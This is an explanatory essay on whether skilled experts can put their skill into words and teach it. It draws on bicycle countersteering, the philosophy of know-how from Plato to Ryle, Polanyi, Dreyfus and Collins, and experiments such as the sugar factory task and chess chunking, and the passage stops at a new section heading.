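# Expert skill and the ability to explain it: does being good at something mean being able to teach it?

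## Doing a thing, explaining it, teaching it and finding rules that hold

Research on expertise studies people who perform much better than others in a field such as chess, surgery, music or forecasting. Much of their skill is intuitive. They recognise a situation and act with little step-by-step reasoning, and when someone asks how they do it, they often give an answer that is mistaken or lacks detail. A long-running question is what they can nevertheless pass on, and in particular whether being good at something brings the ability to systematise it, that is, to turn the skill into general, explicit rules that others can test on new people and new cases. Schools, sports clubs and firms make an assumption about this whenever they make their best performer an instructor or pay a successful person for advice.

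### One skill, four abilities

Steering a bicycle round a bend is a useful example because nearly everyone can do it and engineers have worked out what happens. To turn right, a rider first turns the handlebar slightly to the left. The front tyre rolls left and carries the wheels out from under the rider, so the bicycle and rider begin to fall to the right. The handlebar then swings right, into the fall, and the bicycle settles into a right-hand curve. Without the lean, the rider's body would carry straight on as the bicycle turned. Engineers call the initial turn in the opposite direction countersteering. It can last as little as an eighth of a second, and at low speed it disappears among the small corrections riders constantly make to stay upright.

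Cyclists start a left turn by steering slightly to the right, but most cannot say that they do. According to Cycling Weekly's *Does this video prove that most people don't know how bikes work?*, most people would say that you turn the bar left to go left, or perhaps lean left. The magazine describes a demonstration by Derek Muller, who makes the Veritasium science videos. Muller modified a bicycle so that its bar would turn in only one direction, and a left turn was practically impossible without a slight initial steer to the right. A century earlier, the aviation pioneer Wilbur Wright had asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left. He testified in a patent case that none of them stated all the facts correctly at first. Some conceded that they first steered right when he pressed them, and many denied ever having noticed it.

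So saying how one does a thing is a different ability from doing it. Getting a learner to do it is different again, and may require very little of the saying. Parents who would have given Wright the wrong answer still teach their children to ride, by holding the saddle, running alongside and letting go. A correct account, on the other hand, may be no use to the child at all. In a steady bend the angle of lean θ has to satisfy

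tan θ = v² / (g r)

where v is the speed, r the radius of the bend and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second round a bend of 10 metres' radius, that comes to about 14 degrees. The formula is right, but nobody in the saddle measures a radius or solves for an angle. Motorcycle schools, which teach countersteering deliberately, use a phrase short enough to obey at speed: press left, lean left, go left.

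Stating a general rule that survives testing is a further ability, and even specialists have struggled to do it for the bicycle. In *From the archives*, an article first published in 1970, Jones (2006) wrote of riders that "apparently no one knows how they do it". He asked acquaintances why a bicycle stays up and ended with six explanations, including two that were already popular. One of the popular ones was that the front wheel acts as a gyroscope. Jones tested this by mounting a second wheel that spun backwards and cancelled the effect. He could still ride the bicycle easily, although it fell over almost at once without a rider. His own explanation gave a large role to the steering geometry, especially trail, the distance by which the front tyre touches the ground behind the steering axis.

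That account did not hold in general either. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built a small riderless bicycle with the gyroscopic effect cancelled and the trail slightly negative. When they pushed it off at more than 2.3 metres per second and struck the frame sideways, it steered itself upright again. Both features often help, but neither is necessary, and Kooijman and colleagues found no simple condition that guarantees self-stability. For a bicycle with a rider, they give a simpler rule, which is that the rider balances by steering toward the fall. Millions of people were able to ride whichever theory was in favour.

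A false account of a skill may still do harm. Cycle World's *Countering the steering myths* attributes some motorcycling incidents to riders who believed that the bar turns toward the bend and so reacted the wrong way. The article doesn't compare them with riders who knew better, so this explanation is untested. But it is plausible, since a rider might countersteer without noticing on every ordinary bend and then act on the false belief in an emergency.

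### Who counts as an expert

An ordinary cyclist is skilled without being an expert, since most other people can ride too. Intuitive expertise here means reliably superior performance that rests more on fast recognition than on step-by-step reasoning. The main requirement, reliably superior performance, follows *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), which defines expertise as knowledge of a field, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance on tasks in that field.

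Each part of that definition excludes someone. Performance has to be reproducible because an investor who beats the market for a year may have been lucky. Good reasoning is not enough because, as Larrick and Feiler point out, an astrologer may reason consistently and eloquently about the stars while making predictions that bear no relation to what happens. The superiority is also limited to one field. A chess master has no special skill at detecting fraud, and nothing in the definition implies that the master is good at teaching chess.

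Researchers can test for such performance where a field has tasks that capture its essence. Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, gives tournament chess and medical diagnosis as examples. Total scores in a game are a poor measure, according to *Uncovering mechanisms in video game research*, because each player faces a different problem after the first few actions. Researchers can avoid this by using a method from Adriaan de Groot's work on chess, in which every player sees the same position and is asked for the next move.

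Many studies identify experts by job title, years of experience or the opinion of colleagues, which is easier than measuring their skill objectively. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe a research tradition that prefers objective measures to all of these. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that six of the eight studies in one review of eye-tracking research in radiology chose their experts solely by professional level or years of experience. In sport, *Coaching adaptive skill and expertise in Premier League football academies* describes work that takes experience, knowledge and reputation as the signs of an expert coach. These signs can mislead. Ericsson notes that people whose peers call them experts sometimes do no better than novices at choosing stocks or treating psychotherapy patients.

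Choosing experts by reputation or seniority, without measuring their skill, can distort findings about what experts can explain. If a celebrated stock-picker cannot describe the method behind a run of good years, the run may have been luck. In that case there is no method to describe, and the failure reveals nothing about hidden knowledge. Similarly, a study which finds that senior doctors teach no better than junior ones has compared seniority, not skill, if it never measured how well either group diagnoses. A reputation can also depend partly on talking well. The psychologist James Shanteau suggested, in a passage that Ericsson quotes, that supposed experts may keep their clients by showing "extreme self-confidence". A researcher who recruits by reputation may therefore recruit articulate people, and so find a closer link between skill and explanation than really exists.

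The strict definition is hard to apply in some important occupations because they lack an agreed measure of success. It is unclear, for example, what the standard task for a manager would be. In such fields, researchers either identify experts by reputation or do no study, and results based on reputation deserve less weight as evidence of what *skilled* people know.

### Knowledge with and without words

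Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, rules or formulas that someone else can use and test, such as a recipe or the equation for a bicycle's lean. Tacit knowledge guides what people do, but they cannot or do not put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying that we know more than we can tell. The same knowledge can be tacit for one person and explicit for another. For example, a motorcycle instructor can explain countersteering, which most cyclists do without putting it into words.

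An expert who does not explain a skill may still be able to. When Denis Diderot set out in the eighteenth century to describe the crafts of France for the *Encyclopédie*, many guild members refused to answer his questions because their living depended on a monopoly. Ericsson relates that Diderot considered placing assistants with them as apprentices to get the information. Yet Diderot also thought that a full description would not make anyone a craftsman, because "it is not in Books that one can learn to manipulate". An expert may say nothing because they want to keep the skill secret, because words cannot fully convey it, or because nobody asked the right question.

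Automatisation is the process by which practised steps stop needing conscious attention. Larrick and Feiler give the example of driving, where a learner has to remember the instruction to check the blind spot before changing lanes, while a driver with thousands of hours of experience simply checks it. A cue is a feature of a situation that a judgement relies on, such as brake lights two cars ahead. Drivers may respond to such a cue without being able to name it afterwards. Transfer means using what one has learned on one task to do a different task in the same field. A pupil who can park only in the bay where the lessons took place has learned something but cannot transfer it, so any fair test of teaching has to include tasks other than the exercise the teacher set.

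### Three ways to fail between doing and teaching

Suppose a home baker whose bread is always good never goes by the clock, but takes the loaf out when the crust has a certain colour and sounds hollow when tapped. The baker has long since stopped noticing these checks, and tells a friend to bake the bread for forty minutes. The instruction is clear but leaves out both checks. This is a failure of access, the extent to which a person can report the cues and steps that produce their own performance.

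An explanation can also fail because it lacks fit to the learner, which is how well it matches what its hearer already knows and can use. A resident who tells a visitor to turn left where the cinema used to be is describing the route correctly, but the visitor can't follow the directions. Larrick and Feiler reproduce a demonstration of this by the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, a paragraph about arranging things into groups, going elsewhere if the facilities are lacking, and not doing too many at once. Each sentence is accurate, but the paragraph is almost meaningless until the reader learns that it is about laundry. The writer of such a paragraph would find this hard to notice, because they had the subject in mind from the start.

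An expert can report a rule truthfully, and others can follow it easily, without the rule being valid, meaning that following it improves results for people in general. Suppose a gardener who grows excellent tomatoes plants them by the phases of the moon and urges the neighbours to do the same. The neighbours follow the advice without trouble, but their tomatoes do not improve, because the gardener's success came from good soil and regular watering. A method can also work for the expert and fail for everyone else. A runner who recovers unusually well, for example, may thrive on a training plan that would injure most people.

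Practitioners have been wrong about causes since at least Aristotle's time. He drew on fishermen and beekeepers for his books on animals, and some informants told him that female fish conceive by swallowing the male's semen. Fishermen don't need to know how fish reproduce to be expert at catching them. Aristotle's explanation of the error, which Ericsson recounts, was that fish couple very quickly and that no fisherman watches them "for the sake of pure knowledge".

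Any one of the three failures can occur without the others. The gardener knows what they do and explains it in a way the audience can use, but the rule is false. The resident knows the route they take, and it is right, but the visitor cannot use the description. The baker does not follow the forty-minute rule and is mistaken about how the bread gets made, but if forty minutes happened to suit most ovens, the friend would still receive a usable and valid rule. Teachers therefore need a rule that works, but they do not strictly need insight into their own performance, because they can also take the rule from a manual or from watching pupils.

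Although the failures are logically independent, there is reason to suspect that two of them tend to occur together in practice. Larrick and Feiler argue that as a task becomes automatic, a person loses track of its separate steps, and that growing expertise also takes the person further from the novice's point of view. If so, practice damages both access and fit, and the best performers might be among the worst teachers. They add that teaching is itself a form of expertise that requires experience, which would allow for experts who have learned to teach.

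### What each kind of evidence can test

The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. Better questioning may help when experts can't access what they know, but it won't help the gardener's neighbours, who need a trial with two tomato beds.

Philosophical argument can clarify whether "cannot be put into words" means that nobody could ever state the knowledge or only that its owner has not, but it cannot measure how much a particular surgeon leaves out. Laboratory experiments are well suited to studying access, because the experimenter controls the situation and can establish which cue changed a person's response, then compare this with the person's own report. To study fit, researchers can ask experts to predict how beginners will do and compare the predictions with how they actually do.

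Teaching experiments come closest to measuring what most people care about. Researchers randomly assign learners to a highly skilled or a less skilled teacher, then measure what the learners can do, preferably on a new task as well as the practised one. A poor result could come from any of the three failures unless the design separates them. Interview studies can estimate how much experts omit by comparing what one expert volunteers with a fuller list, drawn from observation or from several experts together. This comparison doesn't show whether the missing items would have helped a learner.

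Researchers can also infer a rule from a long series of an expert's decisions, without relying on the expert's own account. This avoids the problem of experts' limited access to their own reasoning, and where the true outcomes are available, it also allows a check on validity. Records from schools, universities and sport cover many teachers under real conditions, but strong performers who go into teaching may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and pupils are often not assigned at random. Case studies can follow a single skill closely enough to show where written instructions failed, but not how often this happens.

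The most direct way to test whether advice is valid is to give it to new people and compare them with others who did not get it. Even candid interviews with successful people cannot replace this test, because they leave out those who followed the same advice and failed.

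## Philosophical arguments over whether skill can be put into words

The oldest answer is that people who cannot explain what they do have no real knowledge of it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates compares medicine with cookery. A doctor has studied the patient's nature and the reason for each treatment and can explain both, while a cook relies on routine and on remembering what usually pleases people. Socrates therefore calls medicine a craft (*technē* in Greek) and cookery only a knack, which has "no account to give of the real nature of the things it applies" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation, Perseus Digital Library). He puts public speaking in the same class as cookery.

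Socrates accepts that cooks succeed at pleasing people. He even expects that if a cook and a doctor argued before a jury of boys about which foods are healthy, the doctor would starve. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* explains that a Platonic craft must also seek the good of whatever it looks after, and the cook aims only at pleasure. So the comparison doesn't settle the case of someone who reliably does good and cannot say how. Plato's *Laws* comes closer to that case with a slave doctor who treats patients from experience and gives no reasons, while a doctor of free citizens explains the treatment to win the patient's cooperation. The slave doctor laughs at this, as if his colleague were trying to turn the patients into doctors. Unlike Plato, Xenophon, who also wrote dialogues about Socrates, counted cooking among the crafts. He thought that people acquire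 a craft by diligence and training.

Aristotle says in *Metaphysics* that the ability to teach is a sign that a person knows. He describes experience as knowing that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain illness, and that it helped Socrates too. Craft begins with a universal judgement, such as that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness. People with experience know that the remedy works, but people with the craft also know why, which allows them to teach. Yet Aristotle adds that experienced people succeed better than those who have only the theory, because a doctor has to cure Callias, not mankind in general. A good record of cures therefore doesn't prove that a doctor can teach.

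Aristotle's own example of such a universal judgement concerns patients who are "phlegmatic or bilious", terms from a theory of bodily fluids that medicine has since abandoned. A Greek doctor could have taught the rule fluently and explained the causes behind it, and the rule could still have been wrong.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a later relative of the Greek view, according to which an action is intelligent only if the person is considering some relevant truth. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, called this the "intellectualist legend" and argued that it would make intelligent action impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of his argument, which has four premises:

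1. Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact. (This is the intellectualist view, which Ryle assumes in order to refute it.)
3. To use one's knowledge of a fact, one has to contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is itself an action.

Suppose that someone makes an omelette. They must use their knowledge of how to do it. If that knowledge is knowledge of a fact, and using it requires contemplating the fact, then they must contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also an action, so they must know how to contemplate, which means contemplating a second fact, and so on without end. The cook could never start. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the premise that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact.

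His critics reject other premises. Carl Ginet disputed the third, arguing that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because they know that this opens the door, without formulating the thought. The first premise is also too broad, because a clumsy person who trips is not using know-how, unlike a clown who tumbles on purpose. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops early, because people often contemplate a fact without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light does not first decide to think about the light.

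Brian Weatherson rebuilt the regress in 2017 by replacing intention with intelligence. Remembering to check the blind spot, or bringing the right maxim to mind at the right moment, can be intelligent without being intentional. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts that a person can use intelligently or stupidly, then using those facts intelligently takes more know-how, and the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that remembering the maxim is evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that no further know-how has to guide it.

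The regress is a good argument against the idea that skilled people silently consult instructions before they act. It doesn't show that their skill involves no knowledge of facts, and according to *Knowledge How*, some scholars believe Ryle never meant it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate has misappropriated his work.

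In Ryle's chess example, a clever player tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The opponent learns to recite them all but may still play stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. More maxims about when to use the first ones would leave him with the same difficulty.

Ryle wrote that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he cited Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cooking as writers who had extracted principles from good practice. But he considered extracting them a separate job from the practice itself. Giving advice takes at least three further techniques, the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. A person might know enough general truths about driving to teach it well and still drive stupidly, and a clever cook might never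 have considered a general truth about cooking. Ryle thought rules belong in manuals for learners and called them "banisters for toddlers". Near the end of the address he says that experts in fields such as mathematics and tactics can only show what they know. Since he accepted that a cookery book can state correct principles, he must mean that reading one is not enough to learn to cook.

### Knowing a fact without being able to state it

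Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001, largely with an argument from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where it is. The same goes for knowing who can play it or what to do in an emergency, and they argued that it also goes for knowing how. On their account, a person knows how to do something if, for some way *w* of doing it, they know that *w* is a way for them to do it. Knowing a single recipe can therefore be enough for Mary to know how to make pasta. Critics reply that English grammar is poor evidence for this view. Russian has a separate verb for practical know-how, and a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how one plays the piano but doesn't know how to play it.

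A more obvious difficulty is that people can know such a fact and lack the skill. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson's solution relies on modes of presentation, which are ways of thinking about something. The pupil thinks of the stroke as a movement seen from the poolside. A swimmer thinks of the same stroke under a *practical* mode of presentation, one that can direct the swimmer's own arms and legs.

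Many philosophers find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure. John Koethe suspected that it is know-how under another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that it does not solve the problem of the swimmer. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute. On her proposal, to think of a stroke practically is to represent it through instructions one can already carry out. If so, instructions that are practical for one person may be useless to another. For example, a pupil who can't float gains little from hearing "roll to breathe".

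Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a skilled swimmer knows a fact about how to swim, the swimmer may not be able to say what it is. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) holds that some ways of thinking of an object cannot be acquired through description alone, which is why reading a book won't always teach someone a fact. He gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe how he fights left-handers, but expresses his knowledge by acting it out and saying, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer states a fact only in a limited sense. Someone who isn't watching learns nothing from his words, and even a spectator may see only the part of his method that he uses this time.

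Skilled people sometimes describe what they do incorrectly. When ball players follow a ball they are about to catch, their eyes jump ahead of it, but they believe that they are tracking it the whole time. An intellectualist can answer that the players also have a true belief about how to catch, because they act on it successfully game after game. This answer reconciles the theory with the example, but a coach could not discover that true belief by asking the players.

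Some opponents of intellectualism think that brain science has settled the matter. They cite HM, a patient who could not form new memories of facts after surgery. Over ten trials he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, so his improvement cannot have come from remembered facts about the task. But at the start of each trial he could not do the task on purpose until someone told him what it was, so knowledge in words did play some part, even though he improved without becoming able to say any more about the task.

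Ryle and his critics disagree about what kind of mental state a skill is, but both can accept that skilled people are often bad at explaining what they do. Resolving their disagreement would not settle whether a school should let its best mathematician teach.

Under Stanley and Williamson's definition, a skilled person knows a fact about themselves, that *w* is a way for *me* to do it, but a teacher needs to know how other people could do it. A runner who recovers unusually well may know only what suits their own body. Conversely, Stanley and Williamson describe a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt but cannot perform it. Their opponents say the instructor knows only how *one* does the stunt, but that is what the pupils want to learn.

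Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that knowing how to do something amounts to being able to teach it, a view close to Aristotle's. It seems to follow that Ryle's clever cook does not know how to cook if she cannot teach anyone, which is hard to believe if her dinners are always good.

### Attending from the parts to the whole

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, offered an explanation for why skilled people struggle to put their skill into words. He developed it partly to account for the hunches that guide scientists. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he held that such hunches may be aimed at truth even when no one can state them.

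In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi divides tacit knowing into two terms. The proximal term is the clues or parts a person relies on, and the distal term is the whole the person attends to by means of them. Someone reading a letter, for example, relies on the shapes of the words and attends to the news. Polanyi calls awareness of the clues "subsidiary" and awareness of the whole "focal". He argues that people can say what they know focally, but are uncertain or entirely ignorant of what they know only by relying on it.

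He adds that a part loses its meaning when a person attends to it for its own sake, much as a word does when someone repeats it aloud twenty times. The effect is worse in a skill, because a performer who could attend completely to the separate movements would stop performing altogether.

Polanyi claims only that a person cannot attend to the parts of a skill and rely on them at the same moment. The person might still be able to examine a part an hour later, or somebody else might find it with a film camera. In a passage reproduced by *The Competitiveness of Nations*, Polanyi allows that motion studies can identify some of the elementary acts in a skill, and that this may help in training. Countersteering is one such act. But a list of parts leaves out how to join them, which Polanyi called integration and also counted as tacit knowledge. A learner with a complete list would still have to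 practise joining the parts.

### Whether experts leave rules behind

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, proposed that learners begin with rules and gradually stop using them. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. They later renamed them, and the usual sequence is now novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise.

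Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates the later version with driving. An instructor first breaks the task down into features that a beginner can recognise without experience. The novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, a cue that the instructor can point out but not define. A competent driver has too many cues to handle, so he or she adopts a goal, such as leaving the motorway safely, and attends to what matters for it. A proficient driver who approaches a bend in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast but then has to decide what to do, while an expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

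The brothers thought that experts who have to state their rules will fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, and they used this to argue against expert systems, which are computer programs that apply rules stated by specialists. This may be less of a problem for teaching. A driving instructor who recites the speedometer rule has little insight into how he himself drives, but the rule may suit a novice very well.

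How much experts still rely on rules depends on the version of the model. A University of Michigan table of the 1980 stages still lists "rules, guidelines, maxims" under expertise, and lists minimal mental effort only under mastery. The evidence for the model is also weaker than its fame suggests. According to the original abstract, quoted in Xray Delta's *Dreyfus Model*, the model is based on analysis of "careful descriptions of skill acquisition". Such descriptions are a reasonable way to find out how skill feels, but if experts have poor access to their own methods, their feeling that they did not reason is poor evidence that they didn't.

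Defenders of the Dreyfus view often cite choking, when a performer under pressure does much worse than usual. One explanation is that anxiety makes performers attend to movements that would go better without attention. Barbara Montero disputes this reading and argues that experts can think consciously about what they are doing while doing it well. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and colleagues propose that skilled action involves a "mesh" of automatic and deliberate control. For example, a driver on a narrow road may steer automatically while working out whether there is room to overtake. If they are right, the driver should be able to report the reasoning about overtaking but very little about the steering.

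*Troubles with anti-intellectualism* objects to the assumption, which Dreyfus shares with his opponents, that concepts can guide action only through explicit judgements. Dreyfus finds no explicit judgements in fluent performance, so he concludes that only novices act on reasons and principles. But a chess master who moves at once may still be moving for a reason, and may be able to give it if asked.

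### Knowledge in the body and in the community

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that people had conflated several things under the phrase "tacit knowledge" that go unsaid for different reasons. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished three kinds, drawing partly on his earlier studies of scientists who tried to build a laser from written instructions.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of how people deal with one another. People sometimes keep it secret, as Diderot's guild members did, but more often they don't realise that a listener lacks some piece of information, or don't know that something they always do makes a difference. Any single piece of this knowledge could be written down, but writing down all of it would be hard because different readers lack different pieces.

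Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and Collins's main example is balancing on a bicycle. The rules for balancing can also be written down, as engineers have shown, but riders can't use them because a bicycle falls over too quickly. Collins imagines riding where gravity is so weak that the bicycle falls very slowly. The rider could then read and follow the instruction for each correction, as people do when they assemble furniture. So this knowledge can be explained in principle, but people think too slowly to learn it from the explanation.

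Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Riding a bicycle in traffic, unlike just balancing on one, requires knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead", when to insist on right of way and when insisting would be reckless. The answers vary from city to city. Collins believed that nobody knows how to make this kind of knowledge fully explicit. A visitor's guide can list local habits, but the reader still has to judge when each one applies, which is the same problem the weak chess player had. The habits also change after the guide is printed.

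The three kinds are easier to separate in theory than in a person. A surgeon who doesn't tell students how hard to pull on a thread may have forgotten that they don't know, may have no words for the feel of it, or may be following a custom of the hospital, and the omission looks the same in each case.

Collins's other idea bears on who can explain a skill. He and Robert Evans used the term *interactional expertise* for fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise the specialism itself. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 *Nature* reported on a test of what he had learned. He and a physicist in the field each answered seven questions about it, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven of the nine could not tell which answers were the physicist's,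 and the other two chose Collins's.

The test involved only one person and a handful of questions, but its result challenges the view that only a practitioner can talk like one. It does not show that Collins could have taught physics, because the judges assessed whether his answers resembled a specialist's, not whether a student could learn from them.

### Where the positions make different predictions

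Stanley and Williamson's theory predicts almost nothing about what experts will say, because it holds that a surgeon knows the relevant facts whether or not she can describe her method. If she can't describe it, the theory says she knows them under a practical mode of presentation. Ryle's view is easier to test. If advising needs techniques of its own, as he holds, a person's skill should be a poor guide to how well they advise, and learners who memorise good maxims should improve little until they practise and someone corrects them. Aristotle's remark suggests that among people who perform equally well, those who know why their methods work should be the better teachers.

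Polanyi's account implies that skilled people will perform worse when they attend to their separate movements, and recover when they attend to the whole again. They should also be better at reporting what they were trying to do than which cues they relied on. Montero would expect many kinds of attention to do no harm. On the mesh theory, the effect should depend on what the person attends to, and thinking about strategy could well help when conditions change.

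If the Dreyfus model is right, the rules people state should match their decisions most closely when they are beginners and less closely as they improve. The rules experts give would resemble a beginner's course more than their own choices. Critics of the model expect experts to give accurate reasons for at least some decisions, especially in unfamiliar situations where they had to stop and think.

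Collins's typology predicts that better questions will bring out knowledge that is merely unsaid. If the difficulty lies in the body, practice should help a good deal, while more text should help little. If it lies in the customs of a community, learners should need to spend time among its members. His idea of interactional expertise also implies that some people who have never done a job, but have talked for years with those who do it, will describe it as well as practitioners do.

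## Laboratory experiments on skilled people's knowledge of their own methods

To check whether people know their own method, an experimenter has to know it independently. That is difficult for surgery or stock-picking, so psychologists have mostly studied small tasks whose workings they can calculate or control, such as running an imaginary factory, catching a ball or sinking a short putt. Many of the participants were students, and some had practised the task for less than an hour. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people fail to know their own methods than of how much a particular expert could report.

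### How practice can remove access

In 1967, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do, often by repeating instructions to themselves. In the associative stage, they connect the actions and get rid of errors. By the autonomous stage, the actions need so little attention that learners can hold a conversation while performing them. Toner, Montero and Moran explain in *Perils of Automaticity* that theories in this tradition treat automatisation as a defining feature of expertise, a view they question.

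In the early 1980s, the cognitive psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism for the change that the stages describe. Suppose someone learning to type knows that the letter *e* is on the top row and belongs to the left middle finger. To use this fact, the learner has to recall it, keep it in mind and work out a movement from it. After enough repetitions, the learner acquires a direct link between a condition and an action: if the next letter is *e*, move the left middle finger up and press. Links that always follow one another then merge, so typing *the* becomes a single action. Anderson called this process knowledge compilation. The typist no longer recalls the fact in order to type, so there is no recall to notice and report.

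When practice turns a fact into an automatic skill, the fact isn't erased. A typist may still remember it or may forget it through disuse. Kristy Snyder and colleagues tested this in 2014 with typists who averaged 72 words a minute. The typists could correctly place only about 15 of the 26 letters on a blank keyboard. But typists whom the team had learn an unfamiliar layout knew little about where the keys were even early on, so some of what skilled people cannot report may be knowledge they never had in words.

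The term "compilation" comes from computing. A computer can interpret a program line by line, or it can first compile it into a form that runs much faster but no longer shows its intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, use the same comparison and conclude that a novice may be able to report a step that an expert can't. They cite an experiment by Sanford Dean and Randall Martin in which people memorised pairs of items, often with the help of a linking word. Those who practised for ten extra trials after mastering the list reported fewer linking words than the others. This is fairly direct evidence that practice itself reduces what people report, though only for a memory task.

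Chess players rely on another kind of shortcut. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from real games, the master correctly replaced about 16 of some 25 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, though Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled several such studies and found that masters have a small advantage on random boards. The master also put pieces down in quick bursts, and the pieces in a burst tended to attack or defend one another. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks, meaning familiar patterns that memory treats as one unit. Short-term memory holds only a few units, so a master can remember more pieces because each unit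 may contain several.

On their theory, recognising a chunk can also bring a good move to mind. Ericsson and Simon estimate that such recognition takes perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of a second, and they argue that only its result reaches attention. A master may therefore see at once where a knight should go without knowing which feature of the position suggested the move. Chase and Simon's chessboard experiment doesn't test this claim, because it measured memory for positions, not whether players gave the right reasons for their moves. Masters also calculate variations move by move, and they could report these calculations even if the theory is right.

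### Running a sugar factory

One of the best-known demonstrations that people can improve at a task without becoming able to explain it is a computer simulation. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage an imaginary sugar factory. On each turn the player chose a workforce from 1 to 12, in hundreds of workers, and the computer displayed the output, also from 1 to 12, in thousands of tons. The player had to bring the output to 9 and keep it there. The computer used this equation, which the player never saw:

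output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

The noise was −1, 0 or 1 at random. Suppose the last output was 6 and the player chooses a workforce of 9. Ignoring the noise, the new output is 18 − 6 = 12. If the player leaves the workforce at 9 and waits for the factory to settle, the next output is 18 − 12 = 6, and the output keeps alternating between 12 and 6. A better choice is a workforce halfway between the target of 9 and the previous output. After an output of 6, that is 7.5, so a player who chooses 7 or 8 gets an output of 8 or 10, which is as close to 9 as anyone can reliably stay given the noise.

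Practice made people significantly better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction helped them answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk while they worked, but talking without instruction improved neither their control nor their answers. Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the factory better tended to give worse answers.

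That last result has a simpler explanation than the players having learned the equation unconsciously. A good controller soon gets the output close to 9 and keeps it there, and so rarely sees what happens when it is 2 or 12. A poor controller sees the factory in many different states, and so has more experience to draw on if the questionnaire asks about many of them. In two later experiments, the better controllers had seen fewer different changes of state, which supports this explanation.

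In 1989, William Stanley and colleagues asked players to explain the task to somebody else, then measured how well newcomers did with the explanation. The players' own performance improved well before their explanations became useful. Dienes and Berry (1997) cite this work as evidence that people can reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions. But the explanations did eventually improve, so a short experiment may end before people are able to explain what they have learned to do. *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (Sanderson, 1989) reports four experiments in which people had to solve equations by trial and error, designed to find out when verbal knowledge matches performance and when it doesn't.

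### Did the experimenters ask the right questions?

In the most thorough critique of this research, *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed several kinds of evidence for unconscious learning and found none satisfactory. In their view, an experimenter has to meet two criteria before calling knowledge unconscious. The information criterion is that the knowledge people fail to report must be what controls their behaviour. The sensitivity criterion is that the experimenter must have done everything reasonable to get them to report it.

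In a 1967 artificial grammar experiment, Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters generated from hidden rules. They could later distinguish new strings that obeyed the rules from strings that didn't, although they couldn't state the rules. But they may have learned fragments of the strings instead of the rules, which would explain why they couldn't report the grammar. Someone who remembers that many of the strings contained a certain pair of letters will often judge new strings correctly. In later experiments by other researchers, people could mostly mark the part of a string that made it acceptable.

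A sugar factory player may similarly remember that choosing 8 worked when the output was 6. A few dozen such cases would be enough for good control, and the player could probably report any of them. Asking only for the general relation between workforce and output would miss this knowledge. This objection undermines the claim that the knowledge is unconscious, but a player who knows only cases still cannot state the equation, even under skilful questioning. A newcomer would have to infer it from the cases or do without it.

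The sensitivity criterion concerns knowledge that people have but don't report. They may lack confidence in it, or remember it only while performing the task. A questionnaire given afterward, away from the screen, does little to help them report it.

### What people who can catch don't know

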